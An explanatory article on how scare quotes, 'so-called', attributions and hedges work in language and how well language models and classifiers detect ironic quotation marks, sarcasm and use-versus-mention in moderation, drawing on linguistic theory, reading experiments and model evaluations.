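# How language models interpret and produce scare quotes, hedges and other distancing markers

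## What do scare quotes, "so-called" and hedges tell a reader?

Distancing markers are words and punctuation marks that writers use to avoid committing fully to a word or claim. Common ones in English are scare quotes, the adjective "so-called", attributions and hedges. Scare quotes are quotation marks that signal a reservation about the word inside them, rather than only reporting someone's speech. Attributions such as "critics say" assign a claim or term to someone else, and hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think" weaken a claim. Researchers who study language models often call hedges epistemic markers.

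Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process scare quotes, hedges and similar markers in what people type, and produce many themselves. One question is whether a model detects the reservation when a user puts "reform" in quotation marks, as the user expects. Another is whether the model's own use of "perhaps" or quotation marks corresponds to anything in the model, such as lower confidence in the answer or a consistent stance (an attitude to a word, claim or person that a text conveys). Both questions depend on what these markers communicate when people use them, and linguists and philosophers still disagree about part of that.

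### Two commitments

A writer who states "The reform passed" is responsible both for the claim and for the word "reform". If the bill failed, the claim was wrong. If it passed, a reader may accept the claim but still object that the bill only renamed an agency and is not a reform. Bary, Hess and Van Tiel, in *Expressives do shift, but not on their own*, call responsibility for the word a commitment *de lingua*, a commitment to an expression's being appropriate where it is used, and treat it as independent of commitment to the claim. Yates, van Tiel and Bary, in *Scare quotes and speaker commitment*, give the example of a speaker who chooses "freedom fighter" over "terrorist" and so endorses the term, even without meaning to endorse anything.

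Five versions of the sentence show which commitment each marker changes.

| Sentence | Does the writer vouch for the claim that it passed? | Does the writer vouch for the word "reform"? |
|---|---|---|
| The reform passed. | Yes | Yes |
| The "reform" passed. | Yes | No, for a reason the reader has to work out |
| The so-called reform passed. | Yes | No; somebody unnamed uses the word |
| What ministers call a reform passed. | Yes | No; ministers use the word |
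| The reform probably passed. | Only in part | Yes |

"What ministers call a reform" attributes the word to ministers, which is a claim the reader can check. If no minister ever used the term, the sentence misleads even if it describes the vote correctly. The phrase also leaves the writer's own opinion open, so a supporter of the bill could use it in a cautious news report. "So-called" implies that someone uses the word but doesn't identify them. With bare quotation marks, the reader has to work out both who uses the word and why the writer objects to it.

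Writers can combine these markers. In 'The "reform" probably passed', the scare quotes weaken the writer's commitment to the word "reform", and "probably" weaken the commitment to the claim that it passed. Attribution can weaken either commitment, depending on whether it applies to the word or the claim. "Ministers say the reform passed" attributes the claim to the ministers, but it is unclear whether "reform" is their word or the writer's.

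The two commitments are separable, but one can still affect the other. A reader who takes the quotation marks around "reform" as ironic comes to believe that the bill reforms nothing, which the writer has conveyed without asserting.

### The same marks, different jobs

Quotation marks had other uses long before anyone spoke of scare quotes. Writers use them to reproduce someone's words, as in the minister said, "This reform is overdue," and to refer to a word itself, as in "reform" has two syllables. Writers also put them around a term to apologize for it, because it is slang, jargon or not quite right. They may use them for neutral distance, to attribute a term to other people without judging it. They also use them for irony, when they think the term is wrong.

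McCullagh (2017), in *Scare-Quoting and Incorporation*, collected uses like these from style manuals and matched them with examples from print. When *The New York Times* reported a mishap on an offshore drilling platform, it put quotation marks around "wire tensile strength overload", the name of an alarm that few readers would know. When Paul Krugman wrote in the same newspaper of the "studies" that right-wing think tanks produce, he meant that they didn't deserve the name. A *New York Post* headline about a "murderer" moving into a Harlem townhouse is harder to classify. McCullagh groups it with the cases where the writer rejects the word, but headline writers also use quotation marks to attribute an accusation to somebody else, and readers can't tell from the headline alone which was meant. Some of McCullagh's colleagues count a case as scare-quoting only if it contains criticism, while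 others include the neutral cases.

*The Function of Scare Quotes in Hard News* (Nádraská, 2022) shows how often this ambiguity arises in news reports. Nádraská sorted every quotation mark that was not part of fully direct speech in 175 reports from four British broadsheets, about 80,000 words in total. She found 336 partial quotations, in which the reporter borrows a few words from a source, and 92 scare quotes. She could not assign another 70 cases to either group, which is about one in seven of the total and about three for every four clear scare quotes.

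In 56 of Nádraská's 92 scare quotes, the journalist was quoting somebody else's words and also expressing an attitude towards them. In the other 36, the word was the journalist's own. One report recalled that Mr Hayward, whose company's well was leaking oil, had declared that he "wanted his life back" and had then gone yachting. The quotation is accurate and attributed, and the disapproval comes entirely from the surrounding details. Nádraská counted a quotation as a scare quote only if it came with a contrast like this or a pointed repetition, so a less strict reader would have counted more. Any program that classifies quoted words faces the same problem of deciding which quotations to count.

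### Use, mention and echo

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who writes "Reform takes years" uses the word to talk about politics, while someone who writes that "reform" has two syllables mentions it to talk about the word itself. On many accounts, a writer who puts a word in scare quotes does both at once. The writer of 'The "reform" passed' reports that a bill passed and also comments on the term "reform".

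McCullagh thinks the writer does neither. He compares scare-quoting to the way bilingual speakers switch languages mid-sentence, and calls the mechanism incorporation. The reader interprets the sentence using the writer's vocabulary, switches at the opening quotation mark to another speaker's vocabulary and situation, and switches back at the closing mark. For example, the historian Stephen Kotkin writes that General Denikin took the city of Tsaritsyn and "ordered our armed forces to advance on Moscow". Readers easily understand that "our" means Denikin's, not Kotkin's. McCullagh accepts the odd consequence that people can properly assert things in words they do not understand, as a reporter might when passing on the name of an alarm.

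Incorporation explains borrowing well but contempt less well, because on McCullagh's account disapproval is only one of a writer's possible reasons for borrowing. Explaining contempt requires a theory of irony.

In the classical theory, an ironist says one thing and means the opposite. *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (Sperber and Wilson, 1981) proposes instead that the ironist echoes someone else's thought and shows that she thinks it false or ridiculous. She doesn't have to repeat anyone's words. *Irony and relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1998) gives the example of a person who promises to be ready at five at the latest. A sceptical friend can repeat the promise in a mocking tone, or can answer "You're so punctual!", which echoes only the general expectation that people be on time.

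Critics had objected that in many ironic remarks the source of the echo is too vague to identify, and that a theory with so broad a notion of echo could never be proved wrong. Sperber and Wilson reply with cases that their notion excludes. If Peter asks for the salt at dinner and Mary asks for it a little later in identical words, nobody hears an echo, because her words make sense as an ordinary request. In another case, John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament and Mary remarks that he was certainly knocked out early. The irony works if somebody present had expected or hoped for an early defeat, and fails otherwise. But norms and common hopes are always available to echo, which would explain why people often blame by pretending to praise and seldom do the reverse. The theory that irony simply reverses the literal meaning predicts no such imbalance.

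Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, compares the echo theory with a rival theory, in which the ironist pretends to perform a speech act and expects the audience to see through the pretence. Both theories can explain a whole ironic sentence. The echo theory fits scare quotes somewhat better, because a writer can easily echo a single noun, while a pretence that lasts only one word is harder to picture.

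In the running example, 'The "reform" passed', the writer echoes the ministers who chose the word or, if nobody chose it, the common hope that new laws improve on old ones. The echo can carry any degree of scorn. Sperber and Wilson point to Mark Antony, who repeatedly calls Brutus an honourable man in Shakespeare's play, each time more ironically. On their account, some cases are neither clearly ironic nor clearly sincere, so the line between neutral distance and irony is blurred in the language itself, not only by careless reading.

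### Do the marks carry a meaning of their own?

On one family of views, scare quotes convey a writer's doubt about a word by convention, much as words have their meanings by convention. Predelli (2003), in *Scare Quotes and Their Relation to Other Semantic Issues*, proposes a single analysis for scare quotes and some similar uses, and relates them to conventional implicature, which is content that an expression contributes by convention without affecting whether the main claim is true. For example, "poor but honest" and "poor and honest" are true of the same people, but only the first suggests a contrast between being poor and being honest.

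Wislicki (2020), in *Scare quotes as deontic modals*, argues more specifically that scare quotes contain a hidden "should not". If someone writes that this 'doctor' failed five exams as a student, the reader supplies the norm that doctors do not fail medical exams, and concludes that people call this person a doctor but should not. His evidence is that the marks don't have this effect on surnames. Writing that this 'Smith' failed five exams conveys no such reservation, because no norm determines who may be called Smith. The same happens with pronouns.

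The gap is real, but a different context can close it. If Smith is a spy with a forged passport, 'This "Smith" speaks excellent Russian' works, because there is now a reason not to call him Smith. This fits Wislicki's appeal to norms. It also shows how much readers need to know beyond what the sentence tells them.

On the other family of views, the marks only signal that something about the word is unusual, and readers infer nearly everything else from context. Two facts support this. Irony often survives without the marks. If an article has just explained that the reform left every rule in place, readers will recognise "reform" as ironic without any punctuation. The same marks also appear in both the example of the drilling platform's alarm and Krugman's "studies", so the marks alone cannot determine the writer's attitude. This view has more difficulty explaining why "Their reform passed",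 with no surrounding context, becomes ironic when scare quotes are put around "reform".

The dispute affects how much a reader needs to know. If the meaning is conventional, knowing the convention is mostly enough, but if it is inferred, the reader also has to know who uses the word "reform", what people expect of a reform, and where the writer stands.

### What readers do with the marks

A reading-time experiment in English tested when quotation marks take effect. Thirty-six native speakers read 60 short scenarios on a screen, pressing the space bar to move from one piece to the next. In one scenario, a young woman wins thirty million dollars in a lottery and gives ten million to cancer research. In the ironic version, she gives sixteen cents. A third version has an unrelated opening about a mouse that damages a prime minister's car. All three continue with the same sentence, which contains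 the phrase "the generous lady", with or without quotation marks around "generous". Each participant saw ten scenarios in each of the six combinations of opening and punctuation.

Readers spent about 18 per cent longer on the phrase when it contained the marks, and the marks slowed them in all three kinds of context. At the end of the sentence, readers of the ironic versions were about 8 per cent faster if they had seen the marks, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). In ironic sentences, the marks added roughly 170 milliseconds at the phrase and saved roughly 160 at the end, so they saved no time overall.

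The better evidence that the marks help comes from a rating task in which participants scored how well each sentence fitted its context, from 1 (extremely well) to 6 (extremely badly). The marks improved the scores of ironic sentences and worsened those of literal ones, and both effects were far larger than chance would explain. Even so, irony without marks and sincere praise with them both scored better than the midpoint.

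The experimenters took the results as support for the view that readers infer the meaning. Readers' tolerance for missing marks is a fair argument for that view, because leaving the marks out should have had a larger effect if they were an essential part of the meaning. The argument from timing is weaker, because readers might also need the rest of the sentence to make use of a conventional meaning, and the early delay may only be a reaction to unexpected punctuation.

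That experiment measured whether readers recognise irony, not whether they hold the writer less responsible for the word. Yates and colleagues tested the second question with facial electromyography, which records electrical activity in the facial muscles. Earlier research had found that people frown more, contracting the muscle at the inner eyebrow, when a speaker breaks a commitment. So if using a word plainly commits the speaker to it and quoting it does not, people should frown more when the speaker disowns a plain word than a quoted one.

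Sixty-two people read short Dutch texts built from 72 sets of items. In one set, a speaker says her neighbour is a tradwife (a woman who embraces the traditional role of housewife), with or without quotation marks around the word. She then either criticises the word ("I find that a ridiculous word") or comments on the situation ("I find that a tiring lifestyle").

Readers frowned more when the speaker attacked a word she had first used without quotation marks than when she attacked one she had put in quotation marks. The difference was 6.7 points (95 per cent credible interval 1.9 to 11.5) on a scale where 100 is the frowning muscle's activity before the trial. This directly supports the idea that quotation marks make a speaker seem less committed to a word.

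The comment on the lifestyle produced the opposite pattern. Readers frowned more after the quoted word, by 4.9 points, although the interval (0.3 to 9.8) comes close to zero. Perhaps the marks lead people to expect a remark about the word, and the speaker then talks about something else. The experiment concerns only the word and does not test whether readers become less sure that the neighbour lives as the speaker says. The claim that the two commitments are independent therefore rests here more on argument and intuition than on measurement.

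### "So-called" as introduction and as insult

"So-called" often works like scare quotes, but it can also introduce a term without criticism. Härtl and Seeliger contrast the two uses in *Is a so-called “beach” a beach?* A medical text that mentions the so-called "thyroid inferno" is teaching the reader a name, while a traveller is complaining when he writes that the so-called "beach" was a strip of volcanic grit.

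Härtl and Seeliger favour the explanation that readers interpret "so-called" according to how common the noun is. Readers may not know the term "thyroid inferno", so it is useful to learn that doctors use it. Everybody knows the word "beach", so pointing out that beaches are called that would be useless, and the reader looks for another purpose and finds the ironic one. Härtl and Seeliger cite a large study of German texts which found, as this explanation predicts, that the more frequent the noun, the more likely *sogenannt*, the German "so-called", is to express distance. "Reform" is a common noun, so "the so-called reform" sounds hostile. Recent political coinages are hard cases because they are new to some readers and all too familiar to others.

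An ironic "so-called" conveys at least three things: that someone has used the word, that the word does not really fit, and that the speaker thinks poorly of the thing. Härtl and Seeliger tested which of these a speaker can deny having meant. In their first experiment, 66 German-speaking students read dialogues in which a speaker mentions the delivery of a "so-called bush", a listener asks what that was supposed to mean, and the speaker denies having meant it. The students rated the denial from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (coherent).

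Denying that anyone had called the plant a bush scored 2.25, denying that it was not a real bush scored 2.45, and denying any dislike of it scored 2.73. For comparison, denying a logical consequence of one's own words scored 1.53, and denying a mere suggestion scored 3.59. The differences among the first three scores are small but statistically reliable. Of those three, the claim that somebody had used the word before was the hardest to deny, which fits the view of irony as an echo.

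The second experiment tested how listeners object to what "so-called" conveys. On a scale from 1 to 5, 55 other students rated whether they would object with "That's not true" or "Wait a minute", with higher numbers favouring "Wait a minute". People tend to use "That's not true" against the main point of a statement, and "Wait a minute" to interrupt and challenge something the speaker mentioned in passing. The three contents of "so-called" scored between 3.40 and 3.83, so students leaned towards "Wait a minute" for all of them, more than they did for an aside such as "the new tenant, a musician" (3.09).

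### Hedges

"So-called" is also part of the history of hedges. According to Vlasyan, the linguist Uriel Weinreich grouped it in 1966 with "true", "real" and "strictly speaking", as expressions that comment on language from within a sentence. George Lakoff introduced the word "hedge" to linguistics a few years later, defining hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". In *Hedges* (1973), he argued against logicians, who in his view maintained a convenient fiction that a statement is true, false or without a truth value. He held that truth comes in degrees and that hedges adjust the degree.

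Hedges in this original sense need not express doubt. Someone who writes that a penguin is "sort of a bird" may be certain of the facts about penguins and use the hedge because the category fits them imperfectly. "Sort of a reform" is likewise closer to scare quotes than to "probably". Linguists later extended the term to expressions of the speaker's own uncertainty, such as "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems", which weaken commitment to a claim. Researchers on language models usually use "hedging" in this later sense.

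In Härtl and Seeliger's second experiment, a hedge like "I think" behaved differently from "so-called". Some control items had the form "I think that the new tenant is a musician". When asked how to dispute the part about the musician, students leaned towards a flat "That's not true", with a mean score of 2.29. So a speaker can use a hedge to commit less strongly to a claim and still leave it as the main point of the sentence, fully open to contradiction.

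People also hedge claims they do not doubt, to soften a correction or refusal. A mathematician who has found an error in a colleague's proof may write "I think there may be a problem on page 3" to avoid embarrassing the colleague. Junior staff hedge to their superiors, and reviewers hedge when they give authors bad news. A reader who knows the people involved can usually tell that such a hedge is politeness rather than doubt, but a stranger with only the sentence cannot, because the mathematician would have written the same words after a quick glance at the page.

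## Can models recognise ironic quotation marks?

*Irony Detection in Hebrew Documents* (Shmidman, Weizman and Gerczuk, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, of a small classifier trained only to separate ironic quotation marks from other kinds in Hebrew newspapers. The classifier found nearly nine in ten of the ironic ones, but more than a fifth of the words it labelled ironic were not. No comparable test of a current chat model seems to exist, so the evidence about chat models comes mostly from general tests of irony and sarcasm, in which quotation marks play little part.

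### Quoted words in Hebrew opinion pieces

The dataset contains 4,190 cases of a single word in quotation marks, taken from 2,700 opinion pieces that appeared on Israeli news sites in 2019 and 2020. Three experts in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, read each case in its full article and labelled it as naming, odd word choice or irony.

Naming is the largest class, with 1,889 cases. Columnists put quotation marks around titles and names, such as "gesher" (a political party) and "halel" (a prayer), because Hebrew has no capital letters to set them apart. Odd word choice, which Shmidman and colleagues call lexical peculiarity, has 980 cases. The writer knowingly uses slang, a fresh metaphor or a euphemism, as when a column about a court ruling says that a doctor "blanked on" a defect in a fetus. The remaining 1,321 cases are ironic. One columnist writes that people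 are murdered for not belonging to the "right" religion, echoing and condemning the belief that there is a right one.

Quotation marks for odd word choice and for irony both signal a reservation about the word, so both count as scare quotes in the broad sense. A writer marking an odd word choice half apologises for her own word, while a writer being ironic usually criticises somebody else's. No class covers quotation marks that a columnist uses simply to report another person's word, a use that Nádraská often found hard to classify in news reports. The lack of such a class may be one reason why the experts disagreed on only 59 cases, 56 of them on the border between irony and odd word choice.

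The classifier first uses DictaBERT, a language model for modern Hebrew, to read the sentence and turn the quoted word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word as used in that sentence. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units then uses the embedding to pick one of the three labels. Shmidman and colleagues trained this network on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating the procedure ten times so that each case was in the test set once.

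They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. For irony, precision is the share of the words the classifier labelled ironic that the experts had also labelled ironic, and recall is the share of the experts' ironic words that the classifier found. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a classifier needs both to be high to score well. One that labelled every word ironic would have perfect recall but a precision of only .315, which gives an F1 of about .48.

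| What the classifier received | Irony | Naming | Odd word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence, with the quoted word hidden | .780 | .850 | .491 |
| The sentence, with the word visible | .818 | .903 | .560 |
| The same, plus a summary of the sentence | .825 | .905 | .591 |
| The same, plus up to five preceding sentences | .822 | .908 | .566 |
| Word and summary, plus counts of quotation marks and repeated words | .823 | .903 | .599 |

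The classifier scored .780 for irony even without seeing the quoted word, so the rest of the sentence often reveals the irony. In the sentence about religion, the murders alone suggest that the writer objects to whatever word fills the gap. Revealing the word raised the score to .818. The "summary" in the third row is a single embedding that DictaBERT produces for the whole sentence, and adding it raised the score to .825. With the summary included, the classifier missed roughly 160 of the 1,321 ironic words and wrongly labelled about 330 others as ironic.

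The model did much worse on odd word choice, missing nearly half the cases, with an F1 of .591. Shmidman and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two classes, since both express some distance from the word and differ mainly in how harsh that distance is and whom it concerns. The experts had to make the same distinction and almost always agreed, so the cases are not hopelessly ambiguous.

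In a further experiment, Shmidman and colleagues got better results from a version of the classifier that only had to separate naming from all other uses, in effect detecting whether the marks signal any reservation at all. It reached an F1 of .960 for the words that were not names. So in these columns a small model can tell quite reliably that a writer is distancing themselves from a word, but has more trouble telling contempt from apology.

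### Why more context did not help

When Shmidman and colleagues also gave the model the preceding sentences, its irony score fell slightly, from .825 to .822. They had expected the results to improve, because linguists generally hold that readers need context to understand irony. Adding the number of quotation marks in the paragraph, the paragraph's length and how often the quoted word recurred did not help with irony either, although writers sometimes use many quotation marks to make irony more obvious.

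They attribute this to DictaBERT handling longer passages poorly because it learned mostly from single sentences. They also note that the sentence alone had been enough for most of the ironic words the classifier got right.

A third possible reason is that the extra sentences were often the wrong ones. The classifier received only what came before the quoted word. In one of the study's examples, a columnist describes a politician as a "moderate" right-winger whom a centre party ought to recruit, and only the following sentences make clear that the columnist is mocking the party's reasoning. Another column reports that a parliamentary committee found itself discussing "only" one politician's request for immunity. Readers need to know that the politician stood accused of fraud to see the irony. A model that can process a whole article and has some information about Israeli politics might well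 benefit from context, so the result doesn't show that context is unimportant for scare quotes.

The classifier mislabelled a sentence in which an organisation asks to join a court case as a "friend" of the court. The phrase is the Hebrew legal term for *amicus curiae*, an outsider who advises a court. The experts labelled the quoted word an odd word choice, but the classifier labelled it ironic, perhaps because writers often use warm words like "friend" sarcastically. It made this mistake even though the sentence contained the whole legal phrase.

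The other error went in the opposite direction. A columnist complains that Facebook has completely distorted clear concepts such as "social" or "friends". The experts read the quotation marks as echoing Facebook's misuse of the words and labelled them ironic, while the classifier labelled them as odd word choice. Shmidman and colleagues suspect that the approving phrase "clear concepts", right next to the quoted words, influenced the classifier more than "distorted", which is further away. But the experts' label is also open to question. The sentence is about the concepts themselves, so a writer with no complaint against Facebook could have used the same quotation marks just to mention the words, and the labelling scheme has no class for mention.

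All these figures come from DictaBERT, a small network trained on thousands of labelled examples from one kind of Hebrew text. It represents text as numbers and does not hold conversations. A current chat model is far larger and usually gets no training on this task, so it could do better or worse. Shmidman and colleagues suggest a modest use for their classifier, flagging words that may be ironic, and would want it to be more accurate before anyone deployed it.

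### When people argue about a word

A user who types scare quotes in a chat may be objecting to something the model has just written, whereas columnists mostly aim their irony at people who will not reply. If a chatbot writes that it has fixed a program, and the user answers that the "fix" deleted her files, she is using the quotation marks to reject the chatbot's own word.

In *Scare Quotes as Markers of "Questionable" Word Usages and Misalignment in Conversation*, Garí Soler, Zevallos Huaco and colleagues (2026) labelled a large collection of quoted words by hand, separating scare quotes from other uses, and examined the marks' role when speakers agree or disagree about words. They found that people often use scare quotes to contest or criticise another speaker's choice of word.

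They also found that people often use quotation marks without any scare-quoting when they openly try to settle what a word means. Someone who asks, 'What do you mean by "reform"?' is mentioning the word and has not yet rejected it. A program that searched only for scare quotes would therefore miss some conversations in which a word is in dispute. The study concerns how people write, so it leaves open whether a model can notice that a dispute has begun.

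*Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2025) tested models on a similar task, though with no special attention to quotation marks. The models had to pick out remarks in which a speaker asks what a word means or objects to how somebody has used it. The remarks came from American telephone calls, a collection of British English and a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They were preselected using search patterns such as "you mean", so many looked relevant but were not. For example, "Why eleven?" asks for clarification, but not about the meaning of a word.

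Only 98 of the 4,410 remarks in the test set were real challenges to a word. RoBERTa-large, a text-classification model that the researchers had trained on examples of the task, did best, with an F1 of only .49. They also tested three general-purpose language models, choosing the best of 19 prompts for each. The prompts gave instructions, and most included a few examples. The small model OLMo 2 scored highest of the three, with an F1 of .12, no better than a simple program that looks for typical phrases. OLMo 2 found 33 of the 98 challenges and raised more than 400 false alarms.

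The .49 can't be fairly compared with the .825 from the Hebrew study, because irony made up almost a third of the Hebrew cases, whereas challenges made up about 2 per cent of these remarks. False alarms sharply reduce precision when the target is that rare. Calling every remark a challenge would have given an F1 of about .04. The general-purpose models were also fairly small, with 3, 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and newer models may well do better.

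More context again seemed to hurt the trained models, which usually did best with a single sentence and worse with the surrounding conversation. But the researchers had used the human annotations to choose that sentence, so the models didn't have to find the relevant part of a long Reddit comment, as they would in a real conversation.

### Irony and sarcasm in general

Much more research has tested whether models can recognise irony or sarcasm in a whole post or remark. This research is indirectly relevant to scare quotes, since many of them are not sarcastic. A benchmark may also test whether models can recognise a sarcastic tweet without testing whether they can identify the word the writer is distancing themselves from.

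The early results were poor. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool* (2023) tested models on short scenarios containing metaphors and sarcasm. Models with more parameters understood metaphors better but showed no similar improvement on sarcasm. SarcasmBench (2024) compared eleven large language models with eight smaller models on six datasets. According to the summary in Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert's *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the large models did worse than smaller ones trained specifically for the task, and GPT-4 was clearly the best of the large ones. These results are weak evidence about models released since.

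Schmitt and colleagues found that irony detection depended heavily on the prompt. They tested two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on English tweets that people had labelled as ironic or not. Asking Gemini to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini did best when the prompt included a few solved examples. In SarcasmBench, by contrast, solved examples had worked better without step-by-step reasoning than with it. One proposed explanation was that people grasp sarcasm all at once rather than through a chain of logical steps. The Gemini result is evidence against that as a general rule. It also means that a low score from a single prompt may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

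Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, went further and divided the reasoning among five components. The first rates the literal sentiment of the words from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The second generates a situation in which someone might say them, and the third estimates how people would normally judge that situation. The fourth measures the gap between the literal sentiment and the normal judgement, and the fifth scores how likely the speaker is to intend sarcasm. A simple statistical formula then combines the gap and the intention score into a probability of sarcasm. The system did better than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, and Inoshita and Mizuno found that it needed both the gap and the intention score.

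When a passenger says "Wonderful service" after a three-hour delay, the contrast between the positive words and the bad situation gives the system a reason to suspect sarcasm. This rule is close to the classical theory of irony as reversal, but it fits some scare quotes less well. In the column about the immunity request, the columnist uses "only", which is neither praise nor blame, to echo people who play the matter down. None of the five components checks whose words a speaker might be echoing. Neutral descriptions of bad situations, such as most accident reports, also trigger the rule, and only the judgement of intention can then prevent a false alarm.

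### Other languages and cultures

High scores in other languages need careful interpretation. In *Irony Detection in Urdu Text*, Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2025) translated 1,950 Reddit comments from English into Urdu, and human editors checked that the irony survived. The researchers then trained several models on part of the material. The best, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, reached an F1 of 94.61 per cent.

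However, a much cruder method reached 89.18 per cent. It represented each comment by the average of its word embeddings, which discards word order and any relation between the words. If that detects most of the irony, much of it must be detectable from vocabulary alone, and a model can score highly without understanding what the writer was doing. The researchers also removed special symbols before training but do not say which ones, so the models may never have seen the quotation marks. The comments were originally in English, so the test covers the Urdu language better than the ways Urdu speakers use irony.

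*The Register Gap* (Achi, 2026) started from local usage instead, with 30 short items in Standard English, Nigerian English, Nigerian Pidgin and mixtures of them. "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but a sarcastic complaint when a customer says it to a mechanic after three repairs have failed to fix the car. Switching from English into Pidgin mid-remark can also signal sarcasm, as quotation marks can in writing.

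Gemini 2.5 Flash judged irony correctly in 28 of 29 items without guidance, and in 27 with detailed guidance on Nigerian usage. It identified the variety of English correctly in only a third of the items without guidance, and in nearly three quarters with guidance. So it could recognise irony while misidentifying the variety of English, which Achi says often signals the irony. It probably relied on the descriptions of the situation that came with each item, which Achi admits were richer than anything a program would find on social media.

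GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are stronger than Flash on most general tests, scored lower on Achi's overall scale, and the guidance did not help them. That scale also covers emotion, business risk and what a public relations team should do next, so it doesn't measure irony alone. Achi wrote the framework, chose the correct answers and designed the test for a commercial media-monitoring product. The near-perfect irony score is encouraging for current models, but only 29 items with the context spelled out are weak evidence.

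*A Corpus of Misunderstood Irony on Turkish Social Media* (2026) describes 3,000 tweets that could give models a harder test. The researchers found many of them by looking for reports that somebody had misunderstood an ironic post. They added posts with an irony tag and a random sample, and three people labelled every tweet. Most collections of irony favour posts that are easy to recognise, for instance because the writer added a tag. This one includes irony that readers missed, so it is a better guide to the cases where a model's help would be useful.

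### A test that changes only the quotation marks

None of these studies gives a model the same text with and without quotation marks, and no such test of a language model seems to have appeared elsewhere. This makes it hard to tell whether a model uses the marks at all. Every word in the Hebrew data had them, so their presence could not help the classifier choose between labels. In collections of tweets, posts with quotation marks differ from those without them in many other ways. The Nigerian result suggests that a model can also identify irony from the situation while missing the marker.

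The reading experiment with the lottery winner and the "generous" lady has most of the design needed to test language models, because it combined each kind of context with both versions of the punctuation. The test could use short news items that end with "The reform passed". In one context, the bill leaves every rule in place, in another it changes the law thoroughly, and in a third the item leaves out what the bill does. Each context would appear with and without quotation marks around "reform", making six versions of each item.

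The model would then answer, in separate conversations, whether the bill passed and whether the writer thinks "reform" is the right word for it. For each question, the effect of the marks is the difference between the model's answers to the two versions. If the model interprets scare quotes as people do, the marks should change its answer about the word but not its answer about the vote. The change should be clearest in the third context, where the marks are the only clue.

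If neither answer changes, the model is ignoring the marks. If both change, it is treating them as a general sign of doubt, and it might wrongly tell a user that the vote is in question. An ordinary irony test could easily miss this second mistake, because the model would correctly label the sentence as ironic while misidentifying the target of the irony.

The test would need sentences in which quotation marks do not express criticism, such as those around film titles or the name of the drilling platform's alarm. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by treating every quoted word as suspect. It would also be useful to move the marks to a different word. 'The reform "passed"' hints that something was wrong with the vote, so the answer to the first question should change. Replacing the marks with italics or asterisks would show whether the model responds to quotation marks in particular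 or to any unusual formatting.

Asking a model directly whether quotation marks are ironic also hints that they might be, and a user who writes 'Summarise what the "reform" does' gives no such hint. Some trials should therefore request only a summary, so that researchers could count how often the model repeats "reform" as if the writer had accepted the word. People should do the same tasks for comparison. Participants in the reading experiment tolerated irony without quotation marks quite well, so a model that still recognises the irony when the marks are removed is not making a mistake.

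Researchers could run a quick first test on the Hebrew data by removing the quotation marks from the 1,321 ironic words, asking a chat model whether the columnist objects to each word, and comparing the answers with those for the original text. However, the articles have been online since 2019 and 2020, so the model may have seen them with the quotation marks during training. Newly written sentences would give a more reliable result.

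## Can models tell what a user reports or doubts from what the user asserts?

Recent models usually respond to the difference between "the reform passed", "someone said the reform passed" and "the reform may have passed", but they sometimes ignore the marker and treat a claim the user only reported as one the user asserted. They can also give the marker too much weight, for instance by taking "someone said the reform passed" as a reason to think it didn't.

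Nearly all the evidence concerns whether speakers commit to a claim. Research on people who repeat hateful or false statements to reject them is a partial exception, because these people often object to the wording as well as the claim.

### Repeating a statement to reject it

People who argue against a hateful or false post often have to repeat some of it. Researchers call such replies counterspeech, and automatic moderation can mistake them for the posts they answer. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using pairs of harmful statements and replies. In one pair, a post calls the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply repeats the phrase to say the claim is inaccurate. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4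 words. A program that only looks for suspicious phrases would therefore often find them in both.

The models did two tasks. One was to decide whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it, where "mention" covered both talking about a word and attributing a claim to someone else. The other was to decide, as a moderator would, whether the text was hate speech or misinformation.

GPT-4, the best model in the study, mistook mention for use in 20.00% of the replies to hate speech and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake on about 4% of the harmful statements. On misinformation, the older GPT-3.5-turbo mistook mention for use in only 8.05% of the replies, but it mistook use for mention in 49.76% of the original posts.

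Some of those labels may have been right. In one post that Gligorić and colleagues print as an example of use, the poster says that South Africa's chief justice called the vaccine "satanic", and then calls such ideas delusions. The poster seems to be condemning the claim rather than spreading it. If the data contain many posts like this, GPT-3.5-turbo did better than its score suggests.

In the moderation task, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.89% of the replies to hate speech and 10.21% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged 15.78% of the replies in which it had failed to recognise a mention, but only 4.54% of those in which it had recognised one. A reply that is confusing for some other reason could cause both errors, so this comparison alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

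Changing the prompt gave better evidence that models can tell using language from mentioning it. Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, told it that mentioning hateful or false language does not make a text hateful or false, added solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share of replies wrongly flagged fell to 1.55% for hate speech and 4.18% for misinformation. The share of harmful posts GPT-4 caught also fell slightly, from 80.00% to 77.61% for hateful posts and from 91.98% to 89.57% for false ones.

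The explanation and instruction, without the examples or the reasoning, reduced wrong flags to 5.41% and 7.33%. The instruction also settles whether quoting a slur is allowed. Without it, a model might recognize that a reply quotes a slur and still flag it. Part of GPT-4's original failure in moderation may therefore have come from an unclear task rather than poor reading.

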